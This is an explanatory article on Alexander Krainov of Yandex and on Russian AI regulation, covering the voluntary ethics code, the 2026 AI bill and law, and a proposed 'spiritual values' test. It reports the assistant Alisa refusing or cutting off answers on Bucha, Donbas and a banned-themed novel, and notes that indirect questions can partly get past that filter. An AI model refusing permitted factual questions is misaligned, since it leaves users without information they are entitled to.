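# Alexander Krainov on state regulation of AI in Russia and abroad

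## Who is Alexander Krainov, and why does he oppose early regulation of AI?

Alexander Krainov (Александр Крайнов, also spelled Kraynov) is director for the development of AI technologies at Yandex, the Russian company behind the country's best-known search engine and the voice assistant Alisa. He is associated with opposition to premature regulation, meaning binding rules that a state adopts before anyone understands a technology's uses and harms well. He is also associated with support for self-regulation, in which companies write their own rules and enforce them without legal penalties. The question became practical in 2026, when Russia passed its first law on large AI models. Krainov has been quoted on the subject much less than his reputation suggests.

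### Career and standing

Krainov came to the debate from engineering and product work. According to the speaker notes of ICT Week, a technology forum in Uzbekistan, he started out on a scientific team called Supermatrix, working on the machine design of superconducting matrices. He then became a product director at SPIRIT DSP and its subsidiary SeeStorm, where he worked on audio and video compression, speech recognition and 3D modelling. At Yandex he led computer vision, the software that interprets images, for nine years before moving to experimental AI products. In 2022 Yandex listed him as head of its machine intelligence laboratory. Math-Net.Ru, a Russian mathematics database, lists ITMO University as his second affiliation, along with a seminar talk from December 2023, "Machine Learning in Yandex".

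A Yandex executive's opinion counts in Russian AI policy mainly because officials who want to know how a rule would affect Russian developers have few companies to ask. *Russia’s AI Law Puts Control Ahead of Capability* (Kuteynikov and Popovets, 2026) names four companies that lead the development of foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other services run: the state-controlled bank Sber, T-Bank, the telecoms company MTS and Yandex.

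Krainov has shared a panel with people who work on AI regulation. On September 26, 2024, he appeared with Andrei Neznamov, who runs Sberbank's centre for AI regulation, and Olga Mineyeva, who heads the office of a State Council commission on the data economy, according to a photograph caption in *BRICS Digital Forum. Artificial Intelligence session* (Bogodvid, 2024). The caption does not include their remarks.

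Yandex has an obvious commercial interest in light rules. Testing, paperwork and liability cost money, and those costs fall first on whoever builds the models. But the company's interest is mixed. According to Kuteynikov and Popovets, the 2026 law offers developers state support, a voice in AI policy and possibly protected markets if they meet conditions on ownership, data storage and content. Yandex stood to qualify. The headline of Antipov (2026), *Под суверенную модель подходит «Сбер», под национальную — «Яндекс»*, matched Sber to the "sovereign" model status in the rewritten bill and Yandex to the "national" one.

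The company has also offered to help write the requirements. In August 2026, a government working group discussed a Yandex concept for testing whether AI models comply with "spiritual and moral values", according to Meduza's *Yandex reportedly developed a test to measure AI’s ‘spiritual and moral values.’* (2026), which cites the business daily Kommersant. A company that designs a test is well placed to pass it. Yandex therefore has reason to resist rules that raise its costs and to welcome rules that its rivals would find harder to meet. Its executive's argument that regulation is premature may still be right, but it is worth checking against both motives.

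### What he has said

A search of Russian and English coverage found no statement by Krainov on premature regulation or on self-regulation. The search did not check each Russian business outlet individually, so such a statement may well exist. It found only two quoted remarks, neither about legislation, and a headline that gives his job title.

In May 2024, at an event on rights and freedoms in the digital age, the head of the presidential Human Rights Council complained that the assistant Alisa refused to answer questions about the war in Ukraine. Krainov replied that avoiding the answer was "the best thing we can do for now", because a bad answer would most likely have got the assistant "banned altogether". The Moscow Times reported his reply in English, citing Kommersant, in *Russia's Human Rights Chief Slams Chatbots for Dodging Ukraine War Questions* (2024). It interpreted the reply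 as a hint at criminal prosecution, though the quotation mentions only a ban.

Here a developer describes how the threat of punishment changes a product. Yandex could not tell in advance which answers the authorities would accept, and the penalty for a wrong guess was very large, so it switched the function off. Opponents of early regulation predict this response to vague rules with heavy sanctions. But Russia had no AI law in May 2024. The pressure came from wartime censorship and officials' discretion, and postponing AI legislation would have left both in place.

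His next quoted remark dates from June 3, 2026, at the St. Petersburg International Economic Forum, Russia's main annual business gathering. The government's AI bill was then between its spring consultation and its June rewrite, and companies were fighting over it. According to TASS, the state news agency, Krainov argued that companies with their own search engines would lead in AI, because chatbots look up what their training data lacks and because "search engines are much more difficult to create than large language models". He thought Google was more likely to win than Anthropic, which has no search engine. This forecast favors his own employer, a search company, but it also shows that he sees AI as a race that only a few can lead. Anyone who sees it that way will consider a delay harmful.

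Then, on September 29, 2026, BFM.ru published *Директор по развитию ИИ в «Яндексе»* (2026), a report from an information-security summit. Its headline credited Yandex's "director for AI development", which is Krainov's post, with the view that unequal access to computing power would make Russia fall behind. It did not mention law as a cause.

### The argument, step by step

Since Krainov's statements don't add up to an argument, the case has to be assembled from what Yandex, other companies and Russian officials have said. In its strongest form it runs like this:

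1. Nobody yet understands well how people will use AI or what harm it will do.
2. Rules drafted in that state of knowledge will hit the wrong targets or go out of date quickly.
3. Binding rules cost developers time and money, and a country that falls behind will struggle to catch up.
4. In the meantime the harm stays tolerable, because existing law and the companies' own rules contain it.
5. The state can add or correct rules later, once the harms are clear.

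The conclusion is that the state should hold off on binding AI rules and leave the industry to govern itself for now.

Elvira Nabiullina, who heads the central bank, also supports the premise about ignorance. According to Interfax's *CBR, banks see excessive regulation as main risk for AI development* (2026), in May 2026 she called overregulation the main risk in AI at present and warned against detailed restrictions based on risks that not everyone understands. But she wanted general concepts written into law, along with support for Russian models.

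Natalya Myagchenkovaya of Yandex has come closest to stating a company position on rules that miss their target or become outdated. In December 2026, in RBC's *Законы с коротким сроком годности* ("Laws with a short shelf life"), she discussed why AI is hard to regulate. The piece covers liability for neural networks' mistakes and the difficulty of adapting foreign regulation to Russian conditions.

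The government has supported the premise about cost and lag. In February 2025 it held that premature restrictions may slow technological development, according to www1.ru's *Россия откладывает регулирование искусственного интеллекта на два года* ("Russia Postpones Regulation of Artificial Intelligence for Two Years", 2025). This is also the premise Krainov comes closest to. His 2024 remark describes a sanction shrinking a product, and his 2026 forecast treats AI as a race. Combining the two into the claim that regulation will make Russia lose is a reconstruction he may not accept.

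The record contains no statement from Krainov on the last two premises, that harm stays tolerable in the meantime and that correction stays possible. The conclusion depends most on these two, because someone could accept that AI is poorly understood and that rules are burdensome, and still want rules now if the harm in the meantime were grave or the chance to act were running out.

### Three different complaints about early rules

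People who oppose early regulation often fail to distinguish three claims: that rules written now would be badly aimed, that they would slow developers down, and that existing law is enough. One of these can be true while another is false. A mandatory safety test, for example, may be well aimed and still delay a launch by a month. A ban on something no one was doing may slow nobody, even though it is badly aimed. Existing law could also be enough even if new rules would be well aimed and slow no one, in which case the new rules would merely be redundant.

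To show that rules are badly aimed, a critic has to compare what they forbid with the harms that actually occur, while claims about delay need costs and dates. In April 2026 the companies that reviewed Russia's draft bill predicted that adopting AI would cost more and that products would reach the market later, according to Meduza's *Russian businesses warn AI regulation bill would raise costs and restrict access* (2026), which relays the business outlet RBC. More than 150 experts took part in the review, from organisations that included the oil company Rosneft and the mobile operator MegaFon. The complaint was therefore not limited to firms that build large models, though companies that buy AI have their own reasons to dislike paying more for it. These forecasts came from interested parties, and nobody can now check them against results because the government replaced the draft.

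Anyone arguing that existing law is enough would have to name the statute that covers each harm. No one in this record does so, and Kuteynikov and Popovets give some reason to doubt that existing law was enough. They write that before 2026, Russian developers had to follow rules on personal data and content, but AI largely fell outside the state's controls on the digital sphere.

Krainov's recorded words support only one of the three complaints, that regulation slows developers, and his single example involved no AI law. Myagchenkovaya's points, that laws become outdated and that foreign rules fit Russia badly, belong with the complaint about aim. Nobody quoted here argues that existing law is enough. That would be a strange position for a Yandex executive to defend, since in the 2024 episode existing law and the discretion of the people applying it had silenced the company's own assistant.

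### Is it better to wait?

A well-known form of the timing argument is the Collingridge dilemma, which David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, set out in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). A government can easily steer a new technology but does not know where the harm will come from. By the time the harm is plain, factories, habits and livelihoods depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. One of Collingridge's examples was cars. An early British royal commission thought their worst problem was the dust they threw up from unsealed roads.

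The dust story supports the case against early regulation, because a strict car law from those years would have targeted dust. But the dilemma has a second half, which a century of road building illustrates. Once cities had been built around the car, its harms were hard to undo even when people knew about them.

A little algebra shows what the case for waiting depends on. Let *p* be the chance that a rule written today is well aimed, and suppose that such a rule prevents the harm. Let *m* be the burden of a badly aimed rule, *h* the harm that builds up while the state waits, and *k* the cost of correcting course later. Waiting costs *h* + *k*. Acting now costs nothing extra if the rule is well aimed; if it is badly aimed, society pays *m* and still faces *h* + *k* afterwards. Waiting is then the better choice when

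(1 − *p*) × *m* > *p* × (*h* + *k*).

Suppose an early rule has a one in four chance of being right. Waiting is then better as long as the interim harm and the burden of later correction add up to less than three times the burden of a bad rule. Ignorance strengthens the case for delay because it lowers *p*. But if correction becomes very difficult, *k* outweighs everything else, and if it becomes impossible, waiting is worse for any realistic *p*. So not yet understanding AI justifies delay only if the state can still change course afterwards.

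Russia could correct course late more easily than many countries, where the worry is that AI companies will grow too powerful to regulate. The four Russian developers all depend on state licences, contracts and goodwill, as Kuteynikov and Popovets point out, so the government can impose rules on Yandex almost whenever it likes. This makes *k* smaller and strengthens the case for waiting, at least for harms that a company can reverse by changing its product. The government's power over companies doesn't help people already hurt, or let it recall a model whose weights (the numbers that make it work) anyone can download and keep. A late correction might also be unwise, because a government able to act at any time may use that power to police opinions rather than address the technology's actual harms.

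Bad laws can become as hard to remove as bad technologies. This is a fair argument for caution, but it is also a reason to consider rules that are easy to reverse, such as a duty to report incidents, a statute that expires unless parliament renews it, or a regulatory sandbox, in which companies try out products under relaxed rules while officials watch. Russia has had sandboxes since 2020. Measures like these raise *p* over time because they produce the missing knowledge that was the reason for waiting. If the problem with AI laws is that they become outdated, expiry dates address it about as well as delay does.

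The Russian government also made an argument about timing. Deputy Prime Minister Dmitry Grigorenko said in February 2025 that it was not the time to start with regulation. According to www1.ru, the government added that rules could come too late as well as too early, and that for now it would watch what other countries did. It expected to pass no AI legislation for two years, but the 2026 law was signed seventeen months after Grigorenko's remarks. Neither his reported remarks nor anything found from Krainov specifies what would make binding rules timely, such as a type of incident or a level of use.

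## What would the industry's own rules do in place of law?

If the state holds off on binding rules, the companies' own rules have to keep the harm tolerable in the meantime. One statement by Krainov on such rules predates the remarks quoted above. In November 2021, Kommersant (2021) covered a forum on AI ethics at which large Russian companies had signed a voluntary code. Krainov said that a code helps developers work carefully and avoid repeating known mistakes, and that it lets companies publicly tell society "we are good". Neither reason is an argument against law. Vyacheslav Nikolaev, the head of the telecoms company MTS, did connect the code to law, saying that business should restrain itself without waiting for binding regulation.

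Krainov also argued at the forum that a good average is not enough for AI, and that developers should treat every error as a serious problem because it may discriminate against someone. Industry rules would need to catch individual errors to meet that standard. He put much of the blame on training data. A name or phone number can slip into the data and reveal a person's nationality, and the model may start using it without the developer noticing. He recommended tools that check a model's decisions for discrimination.

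He is also a member of the commission that implements the code and heads the working group on best practices, according to the code's official site, Alliance for AI's *AI Ethics Code*. He was scientific editor of Alliance for AI's *The White Paper on Ethics in AI* (2024), a guide to 42 ethical questions. Its editor-in-chief was Andrei Neznamov of Sberbank, who chairs the commission.

### The AI Code of Ethics

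The AI Code of Ethics dates from October 2021. The Alliance for AI, an industry association that includes Sberbank, wrote it with the government's Analytical Center, and the national AI strategy had called for such a document. Sberbank, Yandex, MTS, Rostelecom and the nuclear corporation Rosatom were among the first to sign, along with several universities. The Code now has 1,294 signatories, according to its official site, which calls it the country's largest institute for self-regulation in AI. Joining is easy enough that the October 2025 list of signatories includes a puppet theatre and a planetarium in Volgograd.

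The Code's Russian text covers civilian AI, but only on matters that existing law and technical regulation leave open. Some provisions are worded as duties. Signatories must obey the law, make sure their algorithms do not deliberately discriminate, and keep a person or company answerable for whatever an AI system does. Others are only recommendations, such as assessing risks, or telling users that they are dealing with a machine when their rights are at stake. An outside risk assessment is "welcome" in special cases for critical systems, provided it does not endanger trade secrets. The discrimination clause has a large exception, which lets a company treat groups of users differently if it openly declares the rules for doing so. The Code calls for the state to take charge of one matter, the use of "strong" AI, meaning general-purpose systems that might improve themselves.

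Each signatory appoints an ethics officer, if possible within two months of joining. These officers elect the commission, whose voting members all come from signatory organisations. Outsiders can attend as observers. A working group draws up criteria and assesses whether signatories meet them. Under the commission's rules, it can ask a company for information. If the company's officer repeatedly withholds that information without good reason, the secretariat may ask the company to appoint someone else.

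The penalty for breaking the Code is removal from the public register, which the commission proposes to a supervisory board. The rules do not provide for fines, compensation for anyone harmed, or the power to halt a product. They also bar the commission from considering how government bodies, courts and the central bank apply the Code, so it cannot review police use of facial recognition, for example. The news headlines on the Code's site are about signings, awards and recommendations, and none mentions an expulsion.

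Removal could still hurt a company that wants public money, because the Code allows the state to consider adherence when it awards support. This gives the Code some force, which comes from the state.

Kommersant noted that Yandex had its own ethical rules before the Code existed. Yandex's *Principles* commit the company to avoiding bias, testing each product rigorously before launch and taking "full responsibility" for its technologies. The company also promises to meet independent safety standards as well as its own, but doesn't name any. No outside body checks whether Yandex keeps these promises, and the company faces no penalty for breaking them. Yandex also undertakes to reflect reality "as fairly, completely and accurately as possible", which it was already finding difficult with its assistant Alisa in 2024.

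### The dispute over Alisa

Krainov's 2024 remark about a ban was prompted by a complaint that Valery Fadeyev, head of the presidential Human Rights Council, made on May 27. Fadeyev was complaining about Alisa and Marusya, a voice assistant from the internet company VK. Neither would answer the questions "Who does Donbas belong to?" and "What happened in Bucha?", the town near Kyiv where Russian forces killed civilians in 2022. Fadeyev had expected hard propaganda from ChatGPT but found that it gave one side's opinion and then the other's, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Head of Russia's Human Rights Council condemns Yandex voice assistants*. He wanted to know why Russian tools hesitated. He considered this a matter of the nation's attitude to its history, not censorship.

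The longest version of Krainov's reply is in *The head of the Human Rights Council criticized "Alice" and "Marusya"* (2024), a translated news report on the anonymous blog Information World Watch. He said that the refusal had no ideological motive. A neural network, he explained, imitates the texts it has seen and fills in the words that people would be likely to write. The algorithm is also partly random, so two answers to the same question can have radically different meanings. He said that Yandex does not edit the answers. On some topics a mistake is "not scary", but on others it could expose the company to criminal liability, so he preferred avoiding the answer to risking a ban. Novaya Gazeta Europe also reports that he mentioned criminal prosecution, which The Moscow Times had presented only as a hint.

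His technical point explains why Yandex chose refusal over a better answer. Suppose that one answer in ten thousand about Bucha would break Russia's wartime laws, and that users ask about it a million times. The assistant would then give a hundred illegal answers. Training can reduce that number but cannot guarantee zero, while blocking the topic very nearly can. In 2021 Krainov had argued that every error matters because someone may suffer from it, but here the concern was that a prosecutor might read it.

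Igor Ashmanov, an IT entrepreneur and member of the council, was not satisfied. Companies market these assistants as companions for children, he said, and a child "should have only one answer". He saw no point in telling a child that one source blames Russian troops for Bucha while another calls it a fake, and he thought the same about teaching history to teenagers. Earlier that month Dmitry Medvedev, deputy chairman of the Security Council, had called Alisa a "terrible coward" for avoiding political questions. According to the report on Information World Watch, he added that its evasions gave grounds for declaring Yandex's managers "foreign agents", a legal label the authorities use against critics.

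Yandex could not have written a rule that pleased all of these people. Fadeyev spoke approvingly of a chatbot that sets out both sides, but Ashmanov did not want children to hear both sides. Silence annoyed everyone, but it was the only response that could not lead to prosecution.

Sberbank had a similar experience a year earlier. A party leader complained to the prosecutor general that the bank's image generator, Kandinsky 2.1, did not draw the Russian flag properly. Sberbank's head, German Gref, later said that prosecutors had summoned people from Sber and Yandex and advised them to "be more careful". Since then, he said, the model has returned a ready-made picture when someone asks for state symbols. Letting a model answer freely is also risky. Meduza's *Commitment to providing facts without bias* (2025) describes a conversation, which a user publicised in August 2025, in which Sber's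 chatbot GigaChat recommended Alexei Navalny and other opponents of the Kremlin when asked for Russian-language bloggers to follow.

Alisa's silence resembles self-regulation only in form. Yandex set the limit itself, no AI law required it, and the company could have lifted it the next day. But Yandex was guessing at what officials would punish, and its own principles called for complete and accurate answers. The AI Code of Ethics could not have protected the company, because under the Code signatories must obey the law and the commission has no authority over state bodies.

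### A test for "spiritual and moral values"

The values test that Yandex proposed to a government working group in August 2026 might make the guessing easier. It would be a national dataset of test questions with reference answers, which anyone could use to compare models. According to CNews (2026), it would also check models against the requirements of the Russian market. A participant in the meeting confirmed that the project was still a concept. Nobody had decided who would be responsible for the content, and the industry was proposing a joint commission of officials, companies and experts.

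Such a test would appeal to a developer in Yandex's position. If the reference answers covered Donbas and Bucha, the company would know in advance what its model should say, and it could point to its score if someone complained. But a committee would then decide the answers to contested questions for every model that takes the test. This is close to what Ashmanov asked for, except that it would apply to everybody and not only to children. The test would also run into the problem Krainov described, because a model that answers partly by chance can pass once and fail the next time. Testers would have to ask each question many times and decide how many failures to allow.

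This would still be self-regulation if companies ran the test on their own models and published the scores. But if officials required a pass for state support, contracts or market access, Yandex would have helped draft a state rule, and failing would affect a company much as a legal penalty would. The 2026 AI law already ties state support to conditions on content, so this second use is plausible. A joint commission would give other companies a say in the questions, but it would not make the test voluntary.

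### Penalties and speed

The usual objection to voluntary codes is that they bind only those who choose to follow them. At the 2021 forum Yakov Somov, director of the education company Lektorium, argued that a start-up should "ignore ethics", look for profit and leave the ethical questions to the state and large corporations. An executive from the oil company Gazprom Neft answered that a buyer needs to be sure a product will do no harm. Large customers could enforce a code by refusing to buy from firms that break it, though Kommersant noted that Russian companies did not yet make such demands.

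*Assessment of ethical aspects of artificial intelligence*, a study on the site of the AI centre at MGIMO, the foreign ministry's university, includes a survey of 80 IT companies in and around Moscow. It found that 49% did not know the Code and that 82.5% of small and medium-sized firms set aside no money for ethics. The researchers recruited companies through newsletters, industry events and personal contacts, so the sample is not representative. If anything, firms found this way are probably better informed than most. Doubts about enforcement are not new. Leushina and Karpov, comparing international AI ethics standards with the Russian Code, asked whether anyone could put such norms into practice and make companies observe them.

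A second weakness is that companies set their own obligations. The commission's published position is that telling people when they are dealing with AI is desirable but should not be a universal requirement. That may be sensible, since labelling every spam filter would help nobody. But the people who took this position mostly work for organisations that build or use AI, and a user who disagrees can do little more than send the commission a message through its website.

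The best argument for the industry's own rules is that they can be updated quickly. The commission meets at least once a quarter and can issue new guidance without waiting for parliament. It has published recommendations on self-driving cars, digital imitations of people and the transparency of algorithms. The alliance has also added codes for particular fields, including a 2025 code for AI in education that requires a review of its principles and recommendations at least once a year. Frequent updates address the complaint that rules on AI go out of date, but they don't help with enforcement, because they have no effect on companies that have never heard of the Code.

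The people who run the Code present it as working alongside law, not replacing it. In *What is “Regulatory Path” for Russia?*, Neznamov, Chache and Churilova (2025), who all work at Sberbank, describe a "hybrid" system that combines ethical rules with statutes and technical standards. They also cite surveys in which the share of AI developers who saw regulation as a major obstacle fell from 35% in 2021 to 22% in 2023. Russia had no general AI law in those years, so the figures are weak evidence of how developers would react to one, but they suggest that most did not feel held back by existing rules.

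### A self-regulating organisation

Russian law already provides for self-regulating organisations, which fall between a voluntary code and direct state control. In these organisations, firms in a trade set common standards and police one another under a statute. The financial sector had 16 of them in July 2025. In *The Concept of a Self-Regulatory Organization in the Field of AI*, Yelin, Usova and Loginov (2026) propose extending the model to AI.

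Every organisation, sole trader and self-employed person who operates AI would have to join the industry organisation. The industry organisation would write standards, hear complaints and certify products with a "Safe AI" mark. It could carry out an unscheduled inspection if a user reported a faulty algorithm. A system that failed would lose the mark and move from a register of good-faith AI use to a public register of bad-faith use. The state could still withdraw the industry organisation's accreditation.

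Members would also pay into an insurance fund to compensate people who are harmed, which the Code does not provide for. The sums are small. Cover would start at 10 million roubles a year and reach 50 million for operators with more than 10 million users, or less than five roubles per user. A single serious failure in a popular service could exhaust the cover.

Other parts need more work. One passage of the paper makes the mark voluntary, but a table of expected results lists compulsory certification. The paper credits the financial bodies with easing the burden on the state and settling disputes out of court, but gives no figures. Under the proposal, the organisation would also control entry to the market. If Sber and Yandex dominated the organisation, they could set the terms for future competitors to enter, and the proposal contains no voting rules to prevent that.

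The plan would need its own federal law, so it would not suit anyone who wants no binding AI rules yet. But once that law passed, the organisation could revise its technical standards without going back to parliament, which would keep most of the speed that makes a voluntary code attractive. Yelin and colleagues suggest starting with pilot bodies in a few sectors and comparing their results with those of the existing rules.

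## What did Russia's draft AI rules propose, and what became law?

In February 2025 the Russian government expected to pass no AI legislation for two years. But in March 2026 its Ministry of Digital Development published a bill covering almost every civilian use of AI. Businesses objected, the government cut the bill down, and in July 2026 the State Duma, the lower house of parliament, passed a law that mostly supports Russian developers of large models. Krainov spoke at two large public events between June and September 2026, but there is no known comment by him on any version of the bill. The position described below is Yandex's.

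### An incomplete pause

When Deputy Prime Minister Grigorenko said it was too early to start with regulation, he meant general rules on developing and using AI. Narrower bills were already in preparation. In December 2024 the government had sent the Duma a proposal that would oblige developers to insure their liability for harm, according to www1.ru, and the ruling party, United Russia, had been working on a bill against AI-assisted fraud since 2023. By November 2025 the Duma also had two bills on AI-made video, one that would have made labels compulsory and one that would have penalised anyone who left them off, according to the law firm KKMP.

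When Grigorenko made his statement, Yandex's position was that rules should address real risks, not phobias, and balance innovation with security. Many rules could meet that standard. A requirement to label faked video is an obvious candidate, because fraud is a real risk.

### The bill of March 2026

The ministry published its bill on March 18, 2026, with a planned start on September 1, 2027. KKMP's briefing of March 20 describes it as Russia's first framework law on AI. The bill exempted defence, state security, policing and emergencies, and covered nearly everything else. It would require developers to make their models safe. Operators, who run AI systems, would have to test them for illegal uses, record incidents and switch a system off at once if it threatened life, health or property. The owner of an AI service would have to tell users that they were dealing with a machine, unless this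 was obvious, and limit the creation of illegal material. Ministries would be able to order surprise inspections and issue binding instructions.

The draft rules would have required companies to tell people when AI made a decision affecting their rights. In cases chosen by the government, people could have refused AI and received the service another way. They could also have appealed against automated decisions by state bodies without going to court first, and claimed compensation for harm.

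Under the bill, a model would count as sovereign or national only if Russian citizens and companies carried out every stage of its development in Russia, using datasets put together there. A separate register would list "trusted" models, which had to meet the security services' requirements and process data only in Russia. State information systems and the state's important critical infrastructure could use only trusted models. The government could also restrict or ban "cross-border" AI, meaning technology with links to more than one country.

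The bill required service owners to label synthetic material with both a visible mark and a machine-readable one. A contract could waive the visible mark. Platforms with more than 100,000 daily users in Russia had to check for the mark and, if it was missing, add it or delete the material. They also had to warn users that detection of AI content is probabilistic, which means that platforms would sometimes get it wrong. Krainov has no recorded view on these provisions. The commission of the AI Code of Ethics, on which he sits, considers disclosure desirable but opposes a universal duty to disclose.

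The bill made developers, operators and service owners liable for an illegal result if they knew, or should have known, that their system could produce it. They escaped liability if they had taken "exhaustive measures" to prevent it and had otherwise obeyed the law. Krainov had said publicly in 2024 that Alisa's answers are partly random and that a wrong one could bring prosecution, so Yandex could hardly have claimed that it did not know. It would have had to rely on the "exhaustive measures" defence, and the most exhaustive measure available is a filter that stops Alisa from answering.

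Alisa already filters its answers in a similar way. *Punished for a Prompt*, an analysis from T-invariant, an outlet for Russian-speaking scientists, reports that Alisa says it does not know enough to answer when asked about *Summer in a Pioneer Tie*, a bestselling novel caught up in the state's campaign against "LGBT influence". Indirect questions can get it to start a real answer, but the filter usually interrupts before the end. The March bill would have made such refusals the safest policy for every developer, and it would also have made it illegal for users to try to get round them.

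T-invariant expected that Yandex and Sber could prove they had taken exhaustive measures, but doubted that small developers of open models could afford to. It thought development of public models would probably stop without this defence.

### The objections of business

The consultation closed on April 15. The requirements for sovereign and national models drew the most criticism, according to Meduza's *Russian businesses warn AI regulation bill would raise costs*. Rosneft called them technically unworkable because open sources contain too little Russian-language data and nobody has built the necessary computing infrastructure. The Chamber of Commerce and Industry and two business associations said that no model then operating in Russia met all the criteria, since every Russian developer relies on foreign components and open datasets. An IT industry association could not tell the difference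 between a sovereign model and a national one. The Association of European Businesses objected to the bill's list of traditional values, arguing that phrases such as "the strong family" are not legal categories and cannot be used to decide whether a model may enter the market.

According to Antipov, companies also warned that the rules on origin would raise the cost of adopting AI by 20–40% and double the time needed to launch products. He gives no calculation behind these figures. The claim that no existing model qualified is better evidence, because officials could check it against a short list of models. It is also a clear example of a badly aimed rule, since the ministry had drafted the status to support Russian models and none of them could get it.

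The presidential council that reviews civil legislation also objected to the bill, finding that parts of it contradicted the Civil Code and undermined copyright. Kirill Chernovol of the Gaidar Institute, an economic research centre in Moscow, warned that AI services could become more expensive. On April 27, President Putin said that Russia had to find its own optimal model of regulation, taking foreign experience into account, according to TASS's *Russia needs to find optimal AI regulation model*.

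In May, bankers also objected to strict regulation. Central bank head Elvira Nabiullina, who had named overregulation as the main risk, told a banking congress that if Russia began restricting AI in detail now, "everything will just come to a standstill here". Andrei Kostin, who runs the state bank VTB, asked for "maximally liberal legislation", and Alfa Bank's Vladimir Verkhoshinsky thought regulation was unnecessary and impossible at this stage, Interfax reported. Nabiullina has no AI product to sell, which gives her opinion more weight than theirs, though the banks she supervises use AI heavily. The rewritten bill roughly matched her request for general concepts and support for Russian models.

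Krainov's remarks at the St. Petersburg forum on June 3, as TASS reported them, did not touch on the bill.

### What the Duma passed

The government presented the new version on June 22. It had 13 articles instead of 21, and "support" replaced "state regulation" in its title. It applied only to foundation models with at least a billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Officials had also dropped the idea of banning foreign neural networks, CNews reported. The concession was limited, because most of the popular foreign services already block Russian addresses and Russians reach them through VPNs. It mattered more to companies that build on foreign models they can download.

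The Duma adopted the law on July 8. The comparison below uses KKMP's account of the March bill and two law firms' accounts of the adopted text, Denuo's *State Duma adopts draft law on regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) and Firm.One's *Закон о поддержке развития технологий ИИ* (2026).

| | March bill | Law adopted in July |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Nearly all civilian AI | Foundation models with at least 1 billion parameters |
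| Developers | Make every model safe | For sovereign and national models only: take safety measures, set operating rules, keep technical documents |
| Operators and service owners | Test for illegal uses, record incidents, halt dangerous systems, tell users they are dealing with AI | Tell users who owns the output and how they may use it |
| Labelling | Services must label; platforms with over 100,000 daily users must check, then label or delete | Services must let users add a label; platforms with over 500,000 daily users must provide the means |
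| Illegal results | Liability for those who knew or should have known; defence of "exhaustive measures" | No provision |
| Citizens | Notice of automated decisions, a human alternative in some cases, appeal, compensation | No such rights in either firm's account |
| State systems | Trusted models only | Government may reserve uses for sovereign and national models |

Denuo points out that the narrower scope leaves specialised systems, such as computer vision and recommendation algorithms, outside the law. Most models that score loan applications or sort job candidates are also excluded, because they rarely have close to a billion parameters. In 2021 Krainov was worried about systems that discriminate without their developer noticing, which is most likely to happen with these models.

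Dropping the liability article left developers still exposed to the ordinary criminal and civil law that worried Krainov in 2024, and it also removed the "exhaustive measures" defence. www1.ru's *AI Law "Lost its Teeth"* reported in June that the government had moved liability and copyright to later rules. For now Yandex has neither the new duty nor the new defence, and it has little reason to let Alisa speak more freely.

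Natalya Kasperskaya, president of the information-security group InfoWatch, became the best-known critic of the new version. On the day of the vote she said that the law was originally meant to contain the risks of neural networks but now only prescribed the use of the technology, according to BFM.ru. Three days later BFM.ru reported her complaint that a week between submission and adoption was unprecedented for the IT industry, and that the law ignored experts' opinions. Her company sells protection against information risks, so she has a commercial interest in stricter rules. Even so, a comparison of the two versions supports her main point. In the April objections that Meduza relayed, companies attacked the rules on origin, trusted models and values, but not a citizen's right to learn that a machine had made a decision. The new version dropped that right too.

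The incident records were also dropped. Under the March bill, operators would have kept them and ministries would have collected them to assess how serious the harm was. Anyone who thinks the state should wait until it understands AI better ought to have wanted to keep these records, since they were an easy way to learn more.

### Does the law favour Sberbank and Yandex?

Critics also said the law could entrench the largest companies, BFM.ru reported on July 5, although some in the market still preferred it to the March bill. The strongest evidence for this criticism is how the criteria changed. In April no Russian model qualified as either sovereign or national. After the June rewrite, Antipov's unnamed sources said that Sber's model met the conditions for a sovereign model and Yandex's met those for a national one. This does not show that the two companies wrote the criteria, because Rosneft,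 MegaFon and the retailer Wildberries had all opposed the old ones, which had to change anyway since no model met them.

The law also narrowed a copyright exception in the draft, a change that attracted less attention. The March bill would have let any developer train on protected works if it had a lawful copy or if the work was publicly available. The adopted law allows this only for sovereign and national models, and Denuo expects developers to pay nothing for it. A start-up whose model has neither status therefore faces a legal risk that Sber and Yandex will avoid if their models qualify.

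German Klimenko, a former internet adviser to Putin who now chairs the council of a digital-economy fund, rejected the charge the day after the vote. He said the large companies would get only critical infrastructure and everyone else had got what they wanted, according to BFM.ru. He has a point about everyone else, because the law does not cover small models. It also lets developers seeking national status build on open foreign models, such as the Chinese Qwen and DeepSeek, which makes the status attainable for companies that could not train a large model from scratch. A foreign partner may hold a stake if Russians keep more than half of the votes.

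But "only critical infrastructure" is a large exception, because in Russian law the term covers banks, hospitals, telecoms, transport and energy. According to the two firms, the adopted text also lets the government decide where companies may use only sovereign or national models. Soloviova (2026), in *Draft Law on AI Technology Regulation*, warned that a similar power in the March bill "creates a closed market for government projects". Firm.One now sees an antitrust risk. High barriers to entry already protect developers of large models, and reserved markets could lead the competition authority to consider them dominant. It could then penalise them for discriminatory terms or for refusing rivals access to data. Firm.One sells antitrust advice, but the mechanism is plausible.

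The law probably favours Sber and Yandex over smaller rivals, to an extent the government will set later. It may also favour Sber over Yandex, because the government may reserve a use for sovereign models alone. If it did so for hospitals, for example, and Yandex held only national status, Yandex would lose those customers to Sber, a state-controlled bank.

### Support with conditions

The 2026 law imposes few general duties, but those who wanted no regulation did not fully get their way. A developer can launch a large model without approval of its owners, its data centres or the model's moral values, but it then gives up state support and any markets the government reserves. Without an AI law, developers would face no such conditions, and a hospital could buy any model it liked.

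Whether that is a free choice depends on how much the government reserves. Suppose meeting the conditions costs a developer 100 million roubles a year. If customers in reserved fields bring in 50 million, the developer will do without the status. But the government could add banking to the list without Parliament changing the law. If that put 500 million at stake, the developer would comply, just as it would under threat of a fine. A company that objects to vague rules and official discretion, as Yandex might after the Alisa affair, has more to fear from this arrangement than from a fixed list of duties.

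By contrast, the law provides almost no protection for a person harmed by an automated decision. The state decided who should own AI models and what values their output should reflect without waiting to learn more about AI, and delayed only the protection of citizens.

### The rules that followed

The first provisions took effect on September 1, 2026. Under the June timetable, developers' duties and the government's power over where models may be used begin on March 1, 2027, and systems already in operation have until September 2032 to adapt. RBC reported in late September that the law did not yet restrict developers, though experts saw possible barriers ahead.

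Most of the law's content will come in implementing rules. The law requires sovereign and national models to be checked for respect for traditional Russian values, and lets the government decide how. Yandex proposed a test that would fill this gap by providing a way to score these values. CNews dates the proposal to August 13, five weeks after the vote. In April, the European businesses had objected that such values cannot support a legal decision.

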